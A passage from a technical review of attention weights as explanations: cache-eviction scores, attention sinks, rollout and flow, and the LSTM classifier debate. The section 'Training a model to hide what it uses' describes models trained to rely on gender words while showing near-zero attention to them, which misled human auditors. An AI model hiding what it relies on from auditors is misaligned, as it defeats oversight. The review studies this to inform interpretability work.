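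The average gain was only 0.2 percentage points, but it was larger where SnapKV's eviction had apparently hurt performance. In the 62 comparisons where SnapKV had scored below the full cache, the new score improved 72.6 percent of the results, with an average gain of 0.54 points. In the other 34, where SnapKV had matched or beaten the full cache, the new score improved only 32.4 percent of the results, with an average loss of 0.44 points.

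Chance could produce some of this pattern. If SnapKV happens to do badly on a set of questions, it falls below the full cache and also becomes easier to beat. Zhang, Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis, using half of the questions to sort the comparisons and the other half to measure the change. The gain shrank to 0.32 points and the loss to 0.20, and the confidence interval for the loss included zero. The benefit where SnapKV had fallen short is therefore better established than the harm elsewhere.

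Among the comparisons where SnapKV had fallen short, the new score gained 0.69 points on average when the pieces of evidence were largely independent, but lost 0.59 when the answer depended on several linked pieces. A score for each token or block cannot show that two pieces are useful only together, however well it accounts for the values.

Bilal and colleagues found that the choice of positions the attention comes from matters more than the removal formula, whose contribution they describe as a minor refinement. Their method has the model write short trial answers, then scores each prompt token by how much removing it would affect those answers. On a Mistral model with a cache of 128 tokens, taking attention from one trial answer instead of the end of the prompt raised the LongBench average from 35.87 to 39.81, and using several trial answers raised it to 40.28. Attention alone can therefore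 rank tokens for eviction fairly well when it comes from the positions that produce the answer.

### An attention weight has no sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it does not show whether a token supports or opposes the model's answer. Suppose that a higher output in the example pushes the model toward the label it chose. Removing A or B raises the output, so these two tokens, which together hold 0.9 of the attention, opposed the label, and only C supported it. The value-aware scores have the same limitation because a vector's length is never negative either. This does no harm in pruning, since dropping a token that strongly opposes the answer would also change the output. But a person who saw A and B listed as what the model relied on would probably think they supported the label.

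In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. Their test removes the token with the largest score in an explanation and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the token's score was positive but the confidence rises, the test counts a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

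The experiments covered nine datasets. Most of the models were networks simpler than transformers, with an attention mechanism. The two transformers answered questions about images, so their tokens included image regions as well as words. The table shows the share of violations for several kinds of score.

| Score | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
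| Attention weight | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Weight × size of value | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Weight × gradient, combined over all layers | not applicable | 0.212 |

In the transformers, the most attended token opposed the prediction almost as often as a random token did. However, attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of deletion effects, compared with 0.00 for random scores. Multiplying the weights by the size of the value reduced the violations slightly but lowered this correlation to 0.14. The attention weights came from the last layer only, and two image-and-text models are a narrow basis for conclusions about language models.

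The gradient in the last two rows measures how the score for the predicted label would change if the attention weight increased slightly. It is positive if more attention to the token would raise that score and negative if it would lower it. One restaurant-style review in the paper, which the model classified as negative, praises "good service" but also complains of "horrible garbage". Attention weights make both phrases look like reasons for the negative label, and only a signed score can show that the praise is evidence against it.

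Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the missing sign, but their follow-up test suggests that attention also fails because it often ranks a token with little influence first, where even a small opposing effect counts as a violation. On Yelp reviews, attention weights alone had a violation rate of 0.31. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate to 0.16, and multiplying them by only its size, which leaves every score positive, reduced it to 0.15. Using both reduced it to 0.02. Size alone also did better than sign alone on the other two datasets in the test.

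The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests did not reliably detect these errors. Both tests add or remove many tokens at a time, so one misleading token at the top of the ranking has little effect on the result. When Liu and colleagues added layers to the simpler networks on two review datasets, violations became more common for almost every kind of score.

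## Adding attention across positions, heads and layers

Random errors tend to cancel when many attention weights are added, but a consistent bias grows with the sum. Wang and colleagues expect a sum over several heads and layers to be more reliable than a single weight, which is true only for random errors. The cumulative score adds over positions, heads and layers, and each of these sums introduces a distortion that more adding does not remove.

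### Positions: early tokens have more chances to score

In a left-to-right model, the first token can receive attention from every position, and the last token only from itself. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly, so that its weights carry no information about content. With four tokens, the weights and totals are:

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
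| from token 1 | 1.00 | | | |
| from token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| from token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| from token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total received | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The totals rank the tokens by position. The gap between early and late tokens widens in longer texts. With 1,000 tokens, the first would receive 7.49, the 500th 0.69 and the last 0.001, and a rule that kept the 300 tokens with the highest totals would keep the first 300. Real heads do not attend evenly, but every left-to-right head gives early tokens this advantage. BERT does not have the problem because each of its positions can attend to all positions, so evenly spread attention would give every token a total of 1.

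An obvious correction is to divide each total by the number of positions that could have attended to the token. This can introduce the opposite bias, because heads often favour nearby tokens. In the second row of the next table, each position gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and divides the other 0.4 evenly among the earlier tokens. (The first token has no earlier tokens and gives itself everything.)

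| Head | Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | average | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Mostly to itself | average | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mostly to itself | total | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The last token has the lowest total but the highest average, because it can receive attention only from its own position, the nearest possible one.

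Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues (2025), in *PACT*, observed both biases in a model that answers questions about images. Such models turn an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens and process them along with the words. Averaging the attention over all positions gave early image tokens higher scores, while averaging only over the positions that could attend to a token gave late ones higher scores. Instead of using attention weights, PACT averages all the queries into one and compares this average with every token's key, taken before the model adds position information. It then multiplies the result by the length of the token's vector. PACT removed 71.3 percent of the image tokens and lost 1.4 percent in performance, while the best earlier method lost 4.4 percent. PACT also merges similar tokens, so the unbiased score may account for only part of the gain.

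### Attention sinks

The first token usually receives far more attention than its early position explains. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found out why this matters when they tried to run models on endless text with a fixed-size cache. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks.

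The model therefore needed tokens in those four positions, but it hardly mattered which tokens they were. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. The removal formula for a single head explains the collapse, because evicting a sink that holds 0.8 of a head's attention multiplies every other weight by five. A sink's deletion effect can therefore be huge if it is evicted and almost zero if it is overwritten. Deleting the first word before the model reads the text is a third case, because the next word then moves into first place and can become the sink.

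Almost any word can act as a sink when it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item first in turn in seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98 percent developed the extreme vector values that accompany sinks in these models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) fed models random tokens and still found sinks. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads gave the first token more than 30 percent of their attention on average with natural text, and 91 percent did with random tokens. In GPT2-XL, a larger relative of the GPT-2 models in the SpAtten experiments, the share was 77 percent with natural text. These results make position a more likely reason that "Du" survived pruning in SpAtten's translation example, if "Du" was the first token.

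Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80 percent of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. They used a strict criterion for sink heads, requiring an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token. In the 8-billion-parameter version, 46 percent of heads met it, compared with 78 percent in the 405-billion version. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token received an average of 46.7 percent of attention in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83 percent in one layer. In a 1,000-token prompt, a 46.7 percent share would be about 875 times the average share of the other tokens.

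### Why models form sinks

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, so the spare weight has to go somewhere, and every position can attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues supported this explanation by training models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose weights do not have to sum to 1, and no sinks formed. They also found that the first token's value vector in Llama 3 8B is much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

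Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks leave a softmax model no alternative. In his task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Away from the trigger the head must output zero, although its weights sum to 1.
2. It could do this by attending to ordinary tokens only if their values were close to zero.
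3. Their values cannot all be close to zero, because the head needs them at the trigger.
4. The head must therefore give nearly all its weight to the first token, which has no content to report and can have a value of zero.

For a model with one layer, the proof covers every position except the trigger. With more layers, it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model without softmax that solves the task and gives the first token no attention.

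Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks help the model as a whole by limiting how much attention mixes the vectors at different positions. Too much mixing makes the vectors alike, and a head that attends to a sink mixes very little. They changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they had removed the special token that normally opens the text.

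Sun and colleagues see sinks as learned switches that let heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. In their 7-billion-parameter models, the share of sinks fell from 46 to 13 percent when they trained only on predictions more than about 1,000 tokens into the text, and perplexity did not change. But Barbero and colleagues found that 120-million-parameter models formed more sinks when trained on longer texts. The two experiments changed different things, since longer training texts still contain many early positions, but the two groups still offer competing explanations.

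According to all these accounts, a large weight on the first token usually means that a head is adding little at that position. SpAtten's score counts this weight toward the token's importance. A reader can easily discount the first token in a list of tokens that survive pruning, but Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can also become attention sinks. These are harder to discount because they sometimes carry information about the text.

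### How newer designs remove sinks

Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate that multiplies its output by learned factors between 0 and 1. The factors depend on the vector at the querying position, so the gate can shut off a head's output without a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and from 83 to 4 percent in the layer with the strong sink. The gated models also performed better. Sun and colleagues confirmed the effect in their own models, where separate gates for each head reduced the share of sinks from 46.0 to 6.4 percent. A single gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 31.2 percent.

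Other attempts have had mixed results. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested an artificial sink with learned parameters. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final design omitted the artificial sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Rizwan, Salam and Uddin could not reproduce the benefit of gating in models of about one million parameters, which may be too small to show it. They also describe Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention, with gates. The other 69 compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, so they have no softmax weights for a cumulative score to add.

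### Heads: equal votes for different jobs

In each head, the attention weights from every querying position sum to 1, regardless of how much the head affects the model's output. Suppose a model has read "the keys to the cabinet" and must choose between "is" and "are". One head attends to the subject and gives "keys" a weight of 0.9. Two others attend to the current word and each give "cabinet" a weight of 0.9. Adding the weights across heads ranks "cabinet" first, even if only the subject head affects the choice of verb.

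Real heads specialise too. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred and otherwise to the opening token. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. A total over all heads hides these roles, and the right weight for a head can change from one text to another. Later methods learn different weights for different heads. SpAtten removes heads with small outputs, but on GPT-2 this reduced memory traffic by a factor of only 1.1, against 3.8 for token pruning, so most heads remain and count equally in the total.

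Sinks reduce this problem because a head that gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token has only 0.05 left to influence the ranking of the others. If a gate instead multiplies a head's output by 0.02, the head has almost no effect, but its attention weights still sum to 1 and may fall on ordinary words. Summing raw weights could therefore be more misleading in a gated model than in one with sinks, unless the score also multiplies each head's weights by its gate.

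### Layers: a position is no longer just its word

Adding attention scores across layers assumes that position 5 represents the fifth word throughout the model. That holds at the start of the first layer. After that, the vector at position 5 also contains information from other positions, and a later head that attends to position 5 receives that mixture.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, identify this assumption as a weakness of methods that sum the attention to a position over layers or heads. To test it on BERT, they trained a function to map each later vector back to its original word. The function recovered most words, but less reliably in later layers. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each vector. A position's own word contributed steadily less with depth but usually still contributed more than any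 other word. Most of the added content came from nearby words.

These results partly support Wang and colleagues' premise that the input tokens still largely determine the later value vectors. But a position's own word can contribute more than any other word and still supply less than half of the position's content. If the word supplied 30 percent and 14 neighbours supplied 5 percent each, the word would be easy to identify, but 70 percent of what a head collected from that position would come from the neighbours.

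### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also raise a problem within a single layer. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely, which it often does not. In the earlier single-head example, tokens A, B and C had values of 2, 0 and 12, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gave an output of 2.4. Weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2 give the same output, although A's weight drops from the largest to zero.

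Different attention weights can generally produce the same output when a text has more than d + 1 tokens, where d is the number of entries in a value vector. The exception is when the change would require lowering a weight that is already too close to zero. In BERT, d is 64, so with 512 tokens a position's weights can vary in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the output.

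Brunner and colleagues remove this freedom by splitting the weights into a part that cannot affect the output and a remainder, which they call effective attention. For A, B and C the effective attention is 0.03, 0 and 0.19, so C now ranks first. In BERT, raw attention peaks at the separator token in the middle layers and at punctuation in the last few, and both peaks disappear in effective attention. However, effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

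One objection is that a head's weights cannot take arbitrary values, since they are computed from queries and keys. According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), whether the weights are identifiable therefore also depends strongly on the size of the key vectors. Two sets of weights that give the same output can also respond differently to deletion. Removing A changes the output by 0.6 with the original weights but has no effect with the alternative weights. Non-identifiability therefore means that the output does not determine the weights, but the actual weights can still affect what happens when a token is removed.

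### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back from a later position to the input words. Both first average the attention weights over heads. Let W be the resulting matrix for one layer, and let I be the identity matrix, which stands for the content that each position keeps through the residual stream. The adjusted matrix gives the two equal weight:

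A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers. For two layers, the rollout is R = A₂A₁, and each row of R shows how much of one position's content comes from each input word.

This example uses invented attention weights. A two-layer, left-to-right model reads "not good film" and makes its prediction at "film". In the first layer, "not" attends only to itself, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, and "film" gives 0.1 to "not", 0.1 to "good" and 0.8 to itself. In the second layer, "film" gives 0.1 to "not", 0.7 to "good" and 0.2 to itself.

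1. After the first layer, the adjusted shares of "not", "good" and "film" are (1, 0, 0) at position "not", (0.4, 0.6, 0) at "good" and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) at "film".
2. In the second layer, "film" takes 0.05 of its content from position "not", 0.35 from "good" and 0.6 from itself.
3. The share of the word "not" in the result is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.22.

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from the prediction back to each word. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

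| Measure at "film" | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in the second layer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second layer's attention weights suggest that "good" matters seven times as much as "not". Attention rollout gives the two words almost equal scores, because much of the information that "film" receives from the position of "good" came from "not". Attention flow ranks "not" above "good".

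Both methods also start from the position that makes the prediction. SpAtten's score for a prompt instead counts attention from every position, including attention that cannot influence the next token. In the last layer of a left-to-right model, only attention from the final position can influence that token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the measures on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between each measure and these changes over 2,000 examples.

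| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention predicted the effects well in the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, and poorly in later layers. Tracing the mixture restored the correlation there but hardly improved on the first layer's 0.69. The task is also unusually simple because the answer depends mainly on one noun.

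The correlations were much weaker on film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared the measures with gradients instead of deletion effects, using 100 sentences and a small BERT-style model. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the same comparison on the verb task.

Rollout and flow leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the differences between heads, and they fix the residual share at one half. Their scores, like attention weights, have no sign. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors change.

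Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods only on models that are not restricted to left-to-right attention, and warn that in left-to-right models the methods would favour early tokens. For example, suppose a left-to-right model has two layers, and each of four tokens attends evenly to itself and the tokens before it. At the last position, rollout gives 0.26 to the first token, 0.19 to the second and 0.16 to the third, although that position attends equally to all three in each layer. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted rollout on a generative model, using average precision, which measures agreement with labels rather than faithfulness. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the adapted rollout scored 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that alters the attention to parts of the input and observes the change in the output.

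### Tokens that pass on their content, and tokens that matter late

As with "not a good film" earlier, a pruned word can leave content behind at other positions, and rollout estimates how much. Suppose a rule prunes "not" from the two-layer example after the first layer. This removes the direct path from "not" to "film" in the second layer, which carried 0.05 of the 0.22 rollout share for "not". The other 0.17 had already moved to the positions of "good" and "film" and would remain.

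Pruning later leaves even more layers for this to happen. If the final position gives 0.1 of its attention to the first word in every layer and the rest to itself, then by the rollout calculation the first word supplies 5 percent of the final position's content after one layer and 40 percent after ten. If a rule then prunes the word, all of that content stays in the final position. Pruning a word at layer 10 therefore shows at most that the remaining layers can do without its position.

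A token can also receive little attention until late in the model. In *DIPrune*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention from the words of a question to the image tokens over 32 layers in models that read images and text. About 47 percent of the key tokens in the last layer had low scores in the early layers. Nearly half of the 20 highest-ranked tokens in the second layer kept high ranks in later layers. For the question "What kind of bar is being advertised?", the part of the image with the answer received little attention in layer 2 and more by layers 8 and 12, while some background regions ranked high throughout.

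A rule that prunes early can therefore discard a token before the model has begun to attend to it. Pruning later only partly solves this for a cumulative score, because the total still includes the early layers. Yang and colleagues add a second score that favors tokens that rise in rank from layer to layer, and by default they prune at layer 10. With 192 of 576 image tokens left, a LLaVA model kept 99.9 percent of its average performance with their method, against 89.4 percent with FastV, which ranks image tokens by average attention. Some of this advantage may come from the late pruning, because by layer 10 the model has had many chances to move image content into the question's tokens.

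The 47 percent figure measures disagreement between early and late attention, not the importance of the tokens. Yang and colleagues selected the key tokens by their scores in the last layer, where each position holds a mixture of information from other positions, and did not delete the tokens one at a time. An image token that ranks high only in the last layer may hold information from its neighbours, including neighbours that an early pruning rule would have kept.

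## Experiments on text classifiers that replace or erase attention

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly through experiments on text classifiers. A typical classifier was an LSTM with a single attention layer on top. This setting was simpler than SpAtten's because each text had only one set of attention weights, so there was no sum over heads or layers that could distort the token ranking.

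### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on twelve tasks, including film reviews, news topics, hospital records and questions about news stories. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text.

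For each text, they compared the attention ranking of the words with two others. One came from leave-one-out deletion, which measures the effect of deleting each word on its own. The other came from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs. The table shows the average τ for some of the tasks. For two-class tasks, the averages are for the class in brackets.

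| Task | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive) | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Sports posts (hockey) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| News topics (business) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

In the LSTM, attention predicted the effects of deleting words better than chance, but only weakly. The agreement was much stronger in the simpler network in the last column, which processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because the LSTM mixes information from different words.

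Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of those words could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out deletion, which was higher than that between attention and leave-one-out deletion by more than 0.2 on average. They also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, which τ would not reveal.

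To test the second expectation, they kept the LSTM's vectors and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum.

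In one negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original attention weights emphasised "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of 0.006.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that produced the same output. A few words in the records indicate diabetes reliably, and the prediction depended on attending to them.

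### Why shuffling the weights can change so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained this insensitivity with a short piece of algebra. Let h_i be the LSTM's vector at word i and α_i its attention weight. The classifier multiplies the weighted average of these vectors by a matrix W and adds a constant b. Since the weights sum to 1, its score is:

W(Σ α_i h_i) + b = Σ α_i (W h_i + b)

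Each bracketed term on the right is the score the model would give if all the attention were on word i. If three words have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of weights gives a total between 1.9 and 2.1, so the weights hardly matter. If the scores are −0.1, 0.1 and 6.0, the weights matter a great deal.

Ordinary LSTMs resembled the first case. On the business-or-world news task, a single word's vector gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.887, because the LSTM had spread the evidence across nearly all positions. Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that kept each vector close to its own word's starting vector. The average probability fell to 0.615, while F1 fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. With the penalty, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points, compared with 3.9 without it. On film reviews, the drop was 43.3 points, compared with 13.4.

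These results show that much of the problem arises in the layers before attention. They do not establish that the penalised models' attention is faithful, because a model can be sensitive to its attention weights and still give a large weight to a word that is not needed for the prediction.

Two further results are relevant to transformers. In a preliminary experiment with ordinary LSTMs on film reviews, shuffling the final attention weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, so deeper models depended less on those weights. Tutek and Šnajder also tried adding each word's starting vector to the LSTM's output, much as a transformer's residual stream does. This had little effect on most datasets. A residual stream may therefore preserve a word's content without making attention to that word matter more.

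### How many items must go before the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) erased attention weights instead of replacing them. They set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the others as in the removal formula for a single head, and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Some attended to words, while others first combined the words of each sentence, then attended to sentences.

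Erasing the item with the most attention usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When the random item had the larger effect, the two items' attention weights tended to be close. But most single erasures had little effect. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither erasing the most attended sentence nor erasing a random one changed the class predicted by the standard models that attend to sentences.

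Serrano and Smith therefore erased items cumulatively, from the top of the attention ranking down, until the predicted class changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by gradient and by attention weight times gradient. As in Liu and colleagues' violation test, they took the gradient with respect to the attention weight, not the word's input.

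The orders can differ. In an invented example with two classes, a positive total means "sports", and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0.75.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 |

The attention order erases A first, which raises the total to 1.0, and then B, which raises it to 4.0. The prediction stays the same until nothing is left. The gradient order starts with C, because extra attention to C would raise the total most. Erasing C alone lowers the total to −0.06, which reverses the decision.

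In the real models, the attention order often did better than a random order but worse than the gradient order. Sixteen of the models mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Part of this advantage probably comes from the sign of the gradient, since erasing by attention can remove items like B, which strengthens the original decision.

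Here too, the results were different in models that attended to words without first mixing information between them. Far fewer erasures were enough to change the decision, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention noisily predicts importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

### The reply: could a real model have produced those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument based on swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead inserted weights that no model had produced. They also searched for these weights separately for each text, which made alternatives easy to find. A two-class prediction comes down to a single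 number, but an average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so many combinations of 179 weights will give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one, so finding an alternative does not make the original false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest checks whether the tasks were suitable for the swapping experiments by training the same LSTM with equal attention on every word. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 on sports posts. They excluded the last two tasks because a model that does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. The swapping results on those tasks are therefore weaker evidence about attention in general. An attention heat map from either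 classifier would also explain little, which supports Jain and Wallace's practical warning.

Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this by training eight models from different random starting points. The models' attention was similar on single sentences from film reviews but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients were therefore less remarkable than they had seemed.

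In response to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, they trained an adversary, a complete LSTM that had to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. One set of parameters had to work for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text. On all four remaining tasks, adversaries matched the original F1 scores with average divergences between 0.41 and 0.51. On the diabetes task, pushing the divergence to 0.65 reduced F1 to 0.690. Alternative attention therefore exists in trainable models, but it is harder to find than Jain and Wallace's results suggested.

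The last test checks whether learned attention weights are arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, trained it on the task, and recorded its F1 score.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
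| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped most on three tasks. On anemia, they helped about as much as the adversary's weights, which had stayed closer to the original on that task. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task.

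That is weaker than showing which words the LSTM relied on. For example, the adversary for full reviews reached an F1 of 0.905 with its attention weights, but the simple network reached only 0.700 with the same weights. The adversary could classify accurately with badly placed attention, presumably because its vectors already contained information from the rest of the review.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

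Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They chose tasks in which a model needs those words for its best accuracy, and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on the chosen words)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if the chosen words receive half of the attention and about 0.01λ if they receive 1 percent. In models with several heads, the penalty is either the average over the heads or the value for the head that gives the chosen words the most attention.

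One of their models was BERT, modified so that the chosen words and the other words could not attend to each other. Only the classification token, which BERT uses for its prediction, could attend to both groups. The penalty applied to the attention from this token. In all three tasks below, training reduced the average attention on the chosen words to less than 0.001 percent.

| Task | Chosen words | Attention before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy without the words |
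|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the person in a biography | gender words | 80.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Surgeon or other physician | gender words | 13.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | the whole review | 59.0% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 50.4% |

The model must still have used the chosen words, because it could not have reached these accuracies without them. The method did not always succeed. On the review task, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 61.0 percent as its attention moved away from the review.

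Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that simpler models got around the penalty. The LSTM copied information about gender into the vectors at neighbouring words, so it still classified over 99 percent of biographies correctly when the researchers set its remaining attention on the gender words to zero. A model that did not mix information between words instead learned much longer vectors for the gender words, which made up for their tiny attention weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50 percent in the same test.

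They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced the LSTM's predictions. The students answered yes for 66 percent of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention and for none when they came from manipulated attention, although the manipulated model also relied on gender. The students also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, giving the manipulated ones 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary ones 3.00.

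An auditor who sees little attention on a word therefore cannot conclude that the model ignores it, especially when the developer has a reason to hide that the model uses it. These results do not imply that ordinary training produces deceptive attention.

### From one attention layer to transformers

Serrano and Smith caution that multi-head attention and self-attention, both used in transformers, may behave differently from the single attention layers they tested. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, came closer to testing transformer attention by including BERT among five types of network, each with an extra attention layer on top. They also deleted words from the text instead of only erasing attention weights, so the network had to process the shortened text from the start.

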